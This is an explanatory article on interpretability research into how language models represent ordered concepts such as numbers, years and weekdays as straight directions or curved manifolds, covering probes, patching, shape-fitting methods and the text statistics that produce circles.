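# Linear and Curved Representations of Ordered Concepts in Language Models

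## What does it mean for a concept to be represented on a line or on a curve?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, and changes that vector in stages until the final version yields a prediction. Interpretability research tries to explain what information the vectors hold at the stages in between and how the network computes with it.

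An ordered concept is one whose values have an order, such as a number, a year or a person's age. These concepts are convenient to study because the order is known in advance. Weekdays and months are cyclic concepts, whose values return to the start. In many models, the vectors for successive values trace a curve, sometimes a circle or a helix, but a straight direction through the same vectors can also encode the order. A model might use either the curve or the straight direction to decide whether 60 is larger than 10, and a plot of the curve does not show which one it uses.

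### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has a separate token for each digit, so "60" takes up two positions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines that model at a number's last digit, the earliest position where information about the whole number is available.

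Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. A stack of layers then updates the vector, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B the residual stream has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers. Every layer adds to it twice:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads move information between positions. A head weights each earlier position by how well a vector computed there matches one computed at the current position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current stream. MLP neurons work at a single position. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and 18,944 neurons. After the last layer, the model scores every token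 in its vocabulary against the final vector and converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021) describes attention and MLP layers as taking their input from the residual stream through linear projections, which compute weighted sums. A weighted sum changes with movement along one direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. Straight directions therefore matter even when a concept's activations lie on a curve, because a neuron's input still comes through weighted sums.

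### Lines, curves and their dimensions

The vectors that a model computes at one layer and token position live in an activation space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. A straight direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and an activation x has the coordinate v·x along it. A concept with values y lies on a line if its activations have the form

x(y) = b + f(y)v

where b is a fixed starting point and f rises with y. The spacing need not be even. If f is the logarithm, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 40 to 80.

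A representation manifold is the curve or surface that the activations trace as the value changes. For example, the parabola x(t) = (t, t²) has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number, t, fixes the position on it. No straight line contains the parabola, so the space it occupies has two dimensions. Its first coordinate is t, so the direction (1, 0) keeps all the values in order. The parabola therefore has a linear component, which is a part along a straight direction that preserves the order. The direction (0, 1) does not preserve the order, because the values −2 and 2 both map to 4.

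A circle also has intrinsic dimension one and occupies two dimensions. An open curve can keep its order along a straight direction from end to end, but a closed curve such as a circle cannot. If the seven days of the week are placed at equal steps around a circle of radius one, with Monday at angle zero, their horizontal coordinates are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate. No other direction preserves the order either, because the coordinate along any direction is a cosine of the angle, which rises for half of the circle and falls for the other half.

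### The linear representation hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The phrase became common in machine learning after 2022 as a name for the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

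Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They identified three existing notions of linearity. In the first, a concept is a one-dimensional subspace, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, measurement, a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. In the third, intervention, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

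Park and colleagues define linear representation using the model's final step, where a context x has a vector λ(x), each possible next word y has a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). They then take counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in only one concept. The concept has a linear representation among the output words if the difference between the two vectors in each pair, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), is a positive multiple of the same vector g. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" then equal αλ(x)·g for some positive α, so the concept can be measured linearly from λ(x). Similarly, the concept has a linear representation among contexts if the differences between pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" all point along one vector h. Adding h to λ(x) then raises the probability of the target concept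 without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues also define an inner product, a rule for measuring angles, under which independent concepts are perpendicular and the vectors g and h coincide.

Park's theory covers only binary concepts, such as male and female or English and French, while ordered concepts such as numbers and dates usually have many values. The proofs also apply only to the vector just before the output, as Lee and colleagues point out, but most experiments on ordered concepts use vectors from the middle layers. The form b + f(y)v is a natural extension to many values, but Park's theorems do not establish it.

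The hypothesis also has a strong and a weaker reading. On the strong reading each concept has one direction. The weaker reading comes from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, in "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that his team's earlier definition had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the latter much deeper, and gave it two conditions:

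- Composition as addition: the vectors for different features add up when the features occur together.
- Intensity as scaling: stretching a feature's vector makes the feature more intense without changing its meaning.

Olah said he was not at all confident that these definitions would last. Lee and colleagues report another use of the labels "strong" and "weak", in which the strong hypothesis holds that all features are directions and the weak one holds that some are. Olah's distinction is instead about what a feature may look like.

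The circle of weekdays contradicts only the strong reading. Suppose the circle lies in a plane in activation space, and a direction perpendicular to that plane records whether the text is in French. The activation for a French sentence about Tuesday is then the sum of a Tuesday vector d and a French vector f. Any later weighted sum, written as a matrix W, acts on the two vectors separately, since W(d + f) = Wd + Wf. Doubling d makes Tuesday stronger without changing its angle. Both of Olah's conditions therefore hold, even though no single direction represents the day. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach the same conclusion about circles of days and months, arguing that linearity does not require a feature to be one-dimensional because a plane is as much a linear object as a line.

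Some layouts are incompatible with the weaker reading. Lee and colleagues cite work on the GRU, an older type of network, in which concentric shells encode a token's position. Scaling a vector there changes which position it represents, which conflicts with the idea that scaling changes a concept's intensity. Curvature alone does not create this conflict.

Even when a concept is represented on a curve, a particular computation can still use a single straight direction. No single direction holds the whole representation on the parabola, but a neuron that responds only to the first coordinate would still receive the values in order.

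### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a linear function, w·x + c, that researchers fit to predict a concept's value from activations. They fit it on some examples, often with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, and test it on others. A probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable to predict. Lee and colleagues describe probes of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes that distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%.

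Principal components are computed without a target. The first is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plots of curved representations usually show two or three of these components. But variance does not measure importance, and the Anthropic note warns that what looks like noise beyond the early components may be essential to the geometry.

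Neither tool changes anything in the model. Activation patching does. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy part of an activation from the "clean" run into the "corrupted" run, and let the model finish. To copy only what lies along chosen directions, Hindupur and colleagues use the formula

x′ = x + PPᵀ(x_clean − x)

where x is the corrupted activation and the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length one. Take x = (1, 2), x_clean = (6, 2) and a single direction P = (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the runs is (5, 0). Its coordinate along P is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and x′ = (2.8, 4.4). Along P the new vector has the coordinate 5.2, the same as the clean one. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) it keeps the corrupted run's value, 0.4.

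In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding P. They explained it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden units, and outputs "true" when those values sum to more than 1.8. Inputs (1, 1) produce hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88. Inputs (0, 1) produce −0.34 and 0.94.

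The first input is represented along a direction that matches neither hidden unit. If the first unit represented it, copying that unit's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would change the output to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its coordinates equal the two inputs. Patching the first rotated coordinate then brings the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

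Nobody knows the rotation in a large model in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the directions until patching along them changes the output as a stated hypothesis predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures success as the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer, so 300 successes in 400 patches give an IIA of 0.75. Because DAS searches for directions that score well, a high IIA should be interpreted more cautiously than a similar score for a direction chosen in advance.

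Steering changes an activation to a value that the researcher chooses, which need not come from another run. Researchers usually add a multiple of a vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes through the interior, where no day lies, so researchers may instead move the activation along a fitted curve.

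A good vector for probing may not be a good vector for steering. The distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) helps to show this. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) measures "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector, and the probe (0, 1) measures "happy" just as well. Adding the cat probe to an activation raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1, while adding (1, 0) changes only the "cat" reading.

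### Presence, causal effect and normal use

Three claims about a direction or a curve are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a representation is that the information is present. A probe that succeeds on held-out examples supports only this claim. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives a toy case in which a network has a single feature for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can predict "red" by adding up the red combinations, although the network has no feature for red.

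A stronger claim is that changing the information changes the output, which patching and steering test. If copying one coordinate from a run with a large number makes the model treat a small number as large, that coordinate can affect the answer.

Editing a coordinate can change a model's answer even if that coordinate doesn't normally decide it. Suppose two directions both encode a number's size, each with the coordinate 2 for large numbers and 0 for small ones, and the model answers "large" when the coordinates sum to more than 1. Copying one coordinate from a large number into the run for a small one gives 2 + 0 = 2, which changes the answer to "large". But if we set the same coordinate to zero in the run for a large number, the other coordinate is still 2 and the answer stays "large". The coordinate is therefore sufficient for the answer "large" but not necessary. Hindupur and colleagues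 state that this limit applies to much of their own evidence, since a model may have other paths to the same answer.

The claim of normal use is that the model relies on this information when nobody intervenes. Researchers can test this with ablation, which removes a component and checks whether performance falls, but if performance holds up, the model may have just switched to a backup route. The evidence is stronger when researchers can also trace which heads and neurons write the information into the residual stream and which ones take it as input, and check whether holding those later components fixed stops a patch from working.

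## What shapes do ordered concepts take, and why do they curve?

To see the shape of a concept, researchers usually run a model on one sentence many times with a different value in it each time. They store the activation at a fixed layer and token position and plot its leading principal components. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, did this for nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They took the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in this model, at layer 19 and at the last token of each text. Six of the nine were:

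| Concept | Text | Samples | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Age | "They are [number] years old." | 99 | line |
| Sentence length | text from the WikiText dataset | 5,000 | line |
| Day of the week | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | circle |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | helix |
| Colour | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |

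Bhalla and colleagues present their plots as evidence of curved geometry, and they describe open-ended numerical concepts as having a linear topology. A path has a linear topology if it has two ends and does not branch, whether it is straight or bent, so ages could have a linear topology without lying along one direction. The plots also do not measure how well a competing shape would fit.

Sparse autoencoders give a more fragmented picture of the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds on the layer-19 activations and found that no small, fixed group of directions accounted for a whole curve. Each direction covered one stretch of the curve, and neighbouring stretches overlapped. When the concept was calendar years, many directions responded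 to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who inspected the directions one at a time would see separate detectors and might miss the curve.

### Scoring one shape against another

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare shapes by a score. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) starts from a hypothesis about how far apart any two values should be. For dates, the method scales the year so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. If δ is the gap between two dates on that scale, three of the hypotheses are:

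- line: d = δ
- semicircle: d = 2 sin(πδ/2)
- circle: d = 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))

The first and last days of the year are 1 apart on the line, 2 apart on the semicircle and 0 apart on the circle. Two more hypotheses use the logarithms of the values, and another places all categories equally far apart, which produces clusters.

SMDS then learns a linear map W from activation space to three dimensions, choosing it so that distances between the mapped activations match the hypothesis as closely as possible. The score, called stress, is the mismatch on examples that played no part in the fitting:

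S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of examples. A stress of zero means a perfect match, and the hypothesis with the lowest stress wins.

The test texts describe three people and a time for each, then break off where the model must supply a name. One example is "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", with two similar sentences, followed by "The first person that took a bus was". Tiblias and colleagues searched across all layers at three positions: the end of the time expression, the end of the prompt and the answer. The best-scoring shapes in five instruction-tuned models (Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B) were:

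| Values in the text | Question | Best-scoring shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | who came first | circle in all five |
| Dates | who was born in a given season | clusters in all five |
| Dates | who was born in a cold or warm month | clusters in three, logarithmic semicircle in two |
| Historical events, 1900–2000 | who is oldest | semicircle in all five |
| Durations | whose workshop ends first | logarithmic line in all five |
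| Frequencies | who does it more often | logarithmic line in all five |
| Times of day | who napped last | circle in four, semicircle in Gemma |

The results agree closely across models, and a control suggests that the structure is real. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels in the duration task, the line hypothesis fit the 3-billion-parameter Llama much less well, with −log S falling from 2.17 to 0.47.

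The choice between neighbouring shapes is less secure. Many evenly spaced points on a perfectly straight line, scaled as well as possible, have a stress of only about 0.01 against the semicircle hypothesis. The stress is so low because the line and the semicircle predict different distances mainly for pairs near opposite ends, and such pairs are few. Small differences in noise or sampling can then determine which shape scores better. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that scores often lie close together. They resampled the data 500 times and found that the leading shape was statistically different from the rest in each task. Resampling can show which shape scores better on average, but the difference may still be small.

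They also warn that the logarithmic lines may come from the dataset. Its durations and frequencies run through days, weeks, months and years, which are spaced roughly logarithmically.

A circle gave the best fit for dates in every model. To say who took a bus first in a given year, a model only needs the order from January to December. Joining December to January does not help, because it places the earliest and latest dates side by side. The best-fitting shape can therefore include structure that is not needed to answer the question.

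In one experiment, Tiblias and colleagues interfered with the model by adding random noise at the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, at the end of the time expression. Noise within a two-dimensional subspace chosen by SMDS lowered accuracy on the date task, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs information from the SMDS subspace. But noise blurs a position on a line as much as a position on a circle, so the results don't show which shape the model uses.

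### One concept, several shapes

The shape reported for years can vary considerably. Years form a helix in Llama-3.1-8B when the text is "The date is [year]", but a semicircle when the text names an event, such as the election of a pope, and the model must identify who is oldest. Tiblias and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Engels and colleagues and by Modell and colleagues, that reported a U shape for twentieth-century years.

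Some of this variation comes from how a model splits text into tokens. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "In the year [year]" and compared activations at the last token. Gemma uses a separate token for each digit, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. This kind of representation combines steady progress through the centuries with a part that repeats with the final digits. In the same model, the largest component for the names of US states mostly separated two-token names such as "New York" from the others, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their maps.

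The shape also depends on context. When the prompt was just the name of a month, "May" sat away from the circle that the other months formed, presumably because the word is also a verb. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded over the layers. Context had a larger effect in the date questions in the second table, where the same three sentences about birthdays led to either a circle or clusters at the end of the prompt, depending on the question that followed them.

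The apparent shape can also depend on the projection. For example, a helix has points (cos t, sin t, ct). Its first two coordinates trace a circle, and its third traces a straight line. Both are linear projections of the same activations, so one researcher can report a circle and another a line, and both can be right. SMDS looks for this kind of projection, so a good score for a circle does not rule out an ordered direction elsewhere in the activation. Tiblias and colleagues raise the possibility that models hold several valid layouts at once.

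### Why similarity by distance produces waves

Karkada and colleagues attribute the curves to a regularity in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so April and May appear together about as often as September and October. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

They develop the theory for word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that assigns one fixed vector to each word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. The embeddings approximately satisfy wᵢ·wⱼ = Mᵢⱼ, where

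Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This measure is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67 if they occur together twice as often. The vectors for a set of words therefore have to reproduce a table of similarities. Under translation symmetry, each entry depends only on the distance between the two concepts.

It takes a few lines to show that such a table produces waves. Number the days of the week 0 to 6, and let the similarity between days i and j be C(j − i), counting round the week. The similarity is the same in both directions, so C(−r) = C(r). A pattern v over the days gives the coordinates along one principal component, up to a scale factor, if multiplying by the table returns the same pattern times a constant:

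Σⱼ C(j − i)vⱼ = λvᵢ

The constant λ is the amount of variation along that component. Now try a cosine wave, vⱼ = cos(ωj), which completes a whole number of cycles in seven days. Writing j = i + r and expanding the cosine of a sum gives

Σᵣ C(r)cos(ω(i + r)) = cos(ωi) Σᵣ C(r)cos(ωr) − sin(ωi) Σᵣ C(r)sin(ωr)

The last sum is zero, because the terms for r and −r cancel. What remains is the original cosine times a constant, so the wave passes the test with

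λ = Σᵣ C(r)cos(ωr)

A sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue λ. The components therefore come in pairs of equal size, and plotting a cosine against the matching sine gives a circle.

Suppose a day has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. Waves with one, two and three cycles per week then have λ = 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30, respectively. Principal component analysis removes the constant pattern when it subtracts the mean. The slowest pair of waves then holds 62% of the variance, and a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The faster pairs bend that circle out of its plane. For the months, a three-dimensional plot by Karkada and colleagues has the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp because its third component completes two cycles a year.

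The argument holds whatever the exact numbers are, as long as similarity depends only on distance and slow waves have the largest λ. The second condition is met when similarity falls off smoothly with distance.

### Ranges with two ends

Years and numbers do not wrap round, so the proof for weekdays does not cover them. Values near an end have neighbours on one side only. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a similarity that decays exponentially, C = exp(−|Δx|/σ), with the values spread evenly over positions x from −1 to 1. The exponential has a convenient property. If a pattern φ(x) satisfies the same test as before, with an integral in place of the sum, then differentiating twice gives

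φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

The solutions to this equation are again sines and cosines, and slower waves again have larger λ. The conditions at the ends of the range determine the allowed frequencies. For the sines, the condition is tan k = −σk, so they do not complete a whole number of cycles over the range. Subtracting the mean shifts the cosines by a constant and changes their allowed frequencies. Plotting any two components against each other gives a smooth curve. The slowest two give an open arch, and the faster ones add the bends that some papers call ripples.

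The formula implies that the first component does not keep the whole number line in order. Let σ = 1, so that similarity falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half the range. The first component is then the slowest wave, sin(2.03x), which peaks at x = 0.77. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rises only between about 11 and 89 and falls outside those limits. Subtracting some of the next sine wave extends the ordered range, which runs from about 6 to 94 with the best-fitting mixture. The direction that best preserves order is thus a combination of components, so a plot of the first one alone can show less order than a linear probe could recover.

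Karkada and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted linear probes on 60 years and tested them on 60 others, using more and more components. Each added component was a faster wave, which improved the resolution on the training years. The error on the test years peaked when the number of components reached the number of training examples, but penalizing large weights removed the peak.

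### How much order a straight direction can keep

A simple curve shows what a straight direction keeps and what it loses. Let t run from 0 to 1 and place each value at

(cos πt, ½ cos 2πt)

The first coordinate falls steadily from 1 to −1, so it keeps the values in order. Since cos 2πt = 2cos²πt − 1, the second coordinate is the square of the first minus ½. The curve is therefore an arc of a parabola, with a linear component along its first axis.

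The spacing along that axis is uneven. The first coordinate separates t = 0.5 from 0.6 by 0.309 but separates t = 0 from 0.1 by only 0.049. A model that read only this coordinate could easily tell which of two values near the middle was larger, but would need much more precision near the ends. The second coordinate separates 0 from 0.1 by 0.095, almost twice as much as the first. It can't replace the first coordinate, because it gives t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 the same value.

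Tilting the direction does not remove the trade-off. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the gap between 0 and 0.1 doubles to 0.102, but the coordinate reverses direction at t = 2/3, so it no longer preserves the order beyond that point. A model with access to both coordinates can do better by using one direction to compare values across the range and another to distinguish values near an end. The curve has a usable linear component, and its curvature adds information about the values that this component crowds together.

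A full circle, like that of the equally spaced weekdays, has no straight direction that keeps all its points in order. A semicircle has one, along its diameter. The semicircles that Tiblias and colleagues found for historical events are therefore compatible with an ordered straight direction, but the circles for dates are not, at least within the plane of the circle.

That last condition matters because real cyclic concepts also have faster waves. The weekdays are seven separate points, so a linear coordinate can jump from Sunday back to Monday without passing through the values in between. Suppose a linear probe has to predict the numbers 1 to 7 for Monday to Sunday. Using only the slowest pair of waves, the best probe leaves 34% of the variance unexplained. With two pairs, it leaves 13% and still puts Monday and Tuesday, and Saturday and Sunday, in the wrong order. With all three pairs,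 it is exact. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a cyclic concept, but it relies on the smallest components, and its numbering jumps from 7 back to 1 at an arbitrary point in the week.

### Do text statistics explain the shapes in language models?

Karkada and colleagues first checked that the symmetry holds in real text. They used English Wikipedia, 2.72 billion words after cleaning, and counted words as occurring together if they were within 16 words of each other. The similarities between months closely followed the exponential form, apart from each month's similarity to itself. The years also fitted well, except for kinks in the curve at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they are not interchangeable with others.

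To test whether the statistics linking months to each other cause the circle, Karkada and colleagues reset every month-to-month entry to the level expected by chance and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern, so the statistics of many words reflect each month's place in the year. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months restored the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

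They explain this with a hidden variable for the time of year. If each word i becomes more common around its season tᵢ, and words occur independently once the season is fixed, then averaging over the year gives words i and j a similarity that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. This model implies the symmetry that the first derivation assumed. It also explains the robustness, because the size of the seasonal components grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries of the table.

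Karkada and colleagues also report that Prieto and colleagues (2026) observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and found that nonlinear autoencoders learn circles from these correlations by approximately performing principal component analysis. This is a similar explanation for a different kind of network.

The theory is extended from word embeddings to large language models because their representations have similar shapes. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for months form the predicted circle and those for years form the predicted open curve. However, the proofs do not cover transformers, whose activations change with context. A theory of fixed word vectors cannot handle "May", which can be a month or a verb. The theory also assumes that the similarity table has no negative λ, which is false for the Wikipedia data. Karkada and colleagues offer a weaker assumption that avoids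 this problem, and say that their simpler version usually gets the relative sizes of the components right but their absolute scale wrong. The theory also does not exclude other causes. For example, ripples may also help a model fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

The word embeddings are a lookup table with no layers that could add months or compare years, yet their months form a circle and a linear probe can recover years from the embeddings. A circle of months in a language model could likewise come from the text it learned from, whether or not the model uses the circle to count through the calendar. Karkada and colleagues think that models do use these shapes, and cite other work on arithmetic and line breaks in support, but their own experiments measure the shapes without intervening on them.

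## What do linear probes and edits along straight directions show about quantities?

Researchers usually fit a linear probe for a quantity y by minimizing the squared error of its predictions, ŷ = w·x + c. They then score it on new examples:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average value. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Testing on new examples is essential because activations have so many entries. In Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 5,120. An unrestricted probe trained on only 1,000 examples can almost always match their values exactly, even if those values are random.

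A linear probe can score highly even when the values do not lie on a line. Suppose the ages from 0 to 100 lie at even steps along a semicircle, with age 100t at the point (cos πt, sin πt). The best linear probe uses only the first coordinate, and its R² is 0.986. Ages evenly spaced on a straight line would give an R² of 1, but a little noise could hide the difference. The errors are largest at the ends, where the probe predicts 9.5 for age 0 and 11.5 for age 10.

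A linear probe's R² can be high even when the activations don't lie along a line or a curve. Suppose a model's activations represent each whole number from 0 to 999 only by its hundreds digit, with ten unrelated vectors for the ten digits. A linear probe can learn to predict the middle of the correct hundred from each vector, which gives an R² of 0.99. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that models' numerical errors are often spread over the digits of the answer instead of clustering around the correct value, which is a reason to take this case seriously. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) could predict the inputs to addition problems with linear probes but could not reconstruct the exact numbers.

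### Controls

A control task checks whether a probe has only memorized its examples. Researchers pair the same activations with random values and fit the same kind of probe. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shuffled the values in one control and replaced the activations with random vectors in another. The probes made no useful predictions in either control.

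These controls do not rule out that a probe relies on a related quantity. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 402 people whose birth year, death year and first working year appear in the Wikidata database. A probe fitted to first working year predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. In Llama 3.1 8B, once they controlled for birth year, the correlation between the working-year probe's predictions and the actual first working years was below 0.2, so the probe's direction mostly represented birth year.

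Spelling can also interfere. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models' representations of numbers mix numerical distance with string edit distance, which counts how many characters must change to turn one number into another.

A probe can also do arithmetic that the model has not done. If an activation holds a and b along separate directions, adding the two probes gives a probe for a + b. The same activation would make a − b equally easy to predict, so a − b is a useful control. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) applies this control to Ouro, a language model that runs its layers in repeated loops. The sum was easier to predict than the difference, and easier than it would be from copies of the digits alone. The activation could still have mixed the upcoming answer with a copy of another input. Testing whether Ouro uses the sum would require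 an intervention.

### Predicting a value or its logarithm

A linear probe's score depends on the scale of its target. Suppose a direction perfectly encodes the logarithm of numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the examples are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. A probe for the logarithm then has an R² of 1, but a probe for the number itself along the same direction reaches only 0.62, even though it puts every value in the right order. A low score for a quantity that varies widely, such as population, may therefore result from probing for the raw value instead of its logarithm.

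The two scales also weight errors differently. An error of 0.1 in log₂ y is about 7% of the number, whether the number is 50 or 5 million, while the total squared error in y itself depends mostly on the largest values.

In *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted probes at the last token of each number to predict its logarithm. Their prompts asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations had an R² above 0.998 on new prompts and a median error of about 2.3% of the number. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19.06%.

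### Does the same direction work in every context?

Yuchi and colleagues also tested probes across notations. The probe for ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe for scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Since a probe trained on a mix of notations worked on both, some direction must encode magnitude in both. The single-notation probes evidently also relied on features specific to the notation they were trained on.

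Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the effect of context more broadly by putting the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, neighbouring numbers, parity and primality. They took activations from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, mostly at three quarters of each model's depth.

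Hu and colleagues first tested whether the nine numbers form the same shape in each task. They used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and uniformly scales one set of points to fit another, then measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers. The relations between numbers were therefore stable across tasks. But rotation and scaling preserve a curve as well as a line, so this result does not favour either shape.

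They also measured whether the tasks use the same directions. They took the leading principal components for one task and calculated how much of another task's variance those components explained. In the mathematical Qwen model, the share was usually below 0.2, although it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for sentences about the next and the previous number. A probe from one task could therefore fail on another even if both tasks arrange the numbers in the same way.

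Hu and colleagues argue that linear maps connect most of these subspaces, because the best-matching directions in two tasks usually had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. This evidence is weaker because searching for matching directions produces high correlations by chance when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, and Hu and colleagues give a shuffled baseline only for the Procrustes comparison.

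Hu and colleagues also found an angle of 88.8° between the direction for magnitude and the direction separating odd from even numbers, and an angle of 68.8° between the direction for magnitude and the one separating primes from composites. The choice of numbers may explain much of this difference. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a direction from the average prime to the average composite will include some magnitude. They did not intervene on any of these directions, so their results do not show which ones the models use.

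### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Yuchi and colleagues found a large gap between what a probe could recover and what a model answered. They trained a linear classifier on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict which number was larger. They then gave the models one worked example and asked the same kind of question. The last column of the table shows the answers after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task:

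| Model | Probe correct | Answer correct | Answer correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.44% | 50.00% | 95.69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.44% | 50.81% | 94.44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.50% | 53.44% | 87.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.81% | 55.06% | 96.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62% | 57.81% | 86.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38% | 64.19% | 84.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88% | 70.00% | 96.19% |

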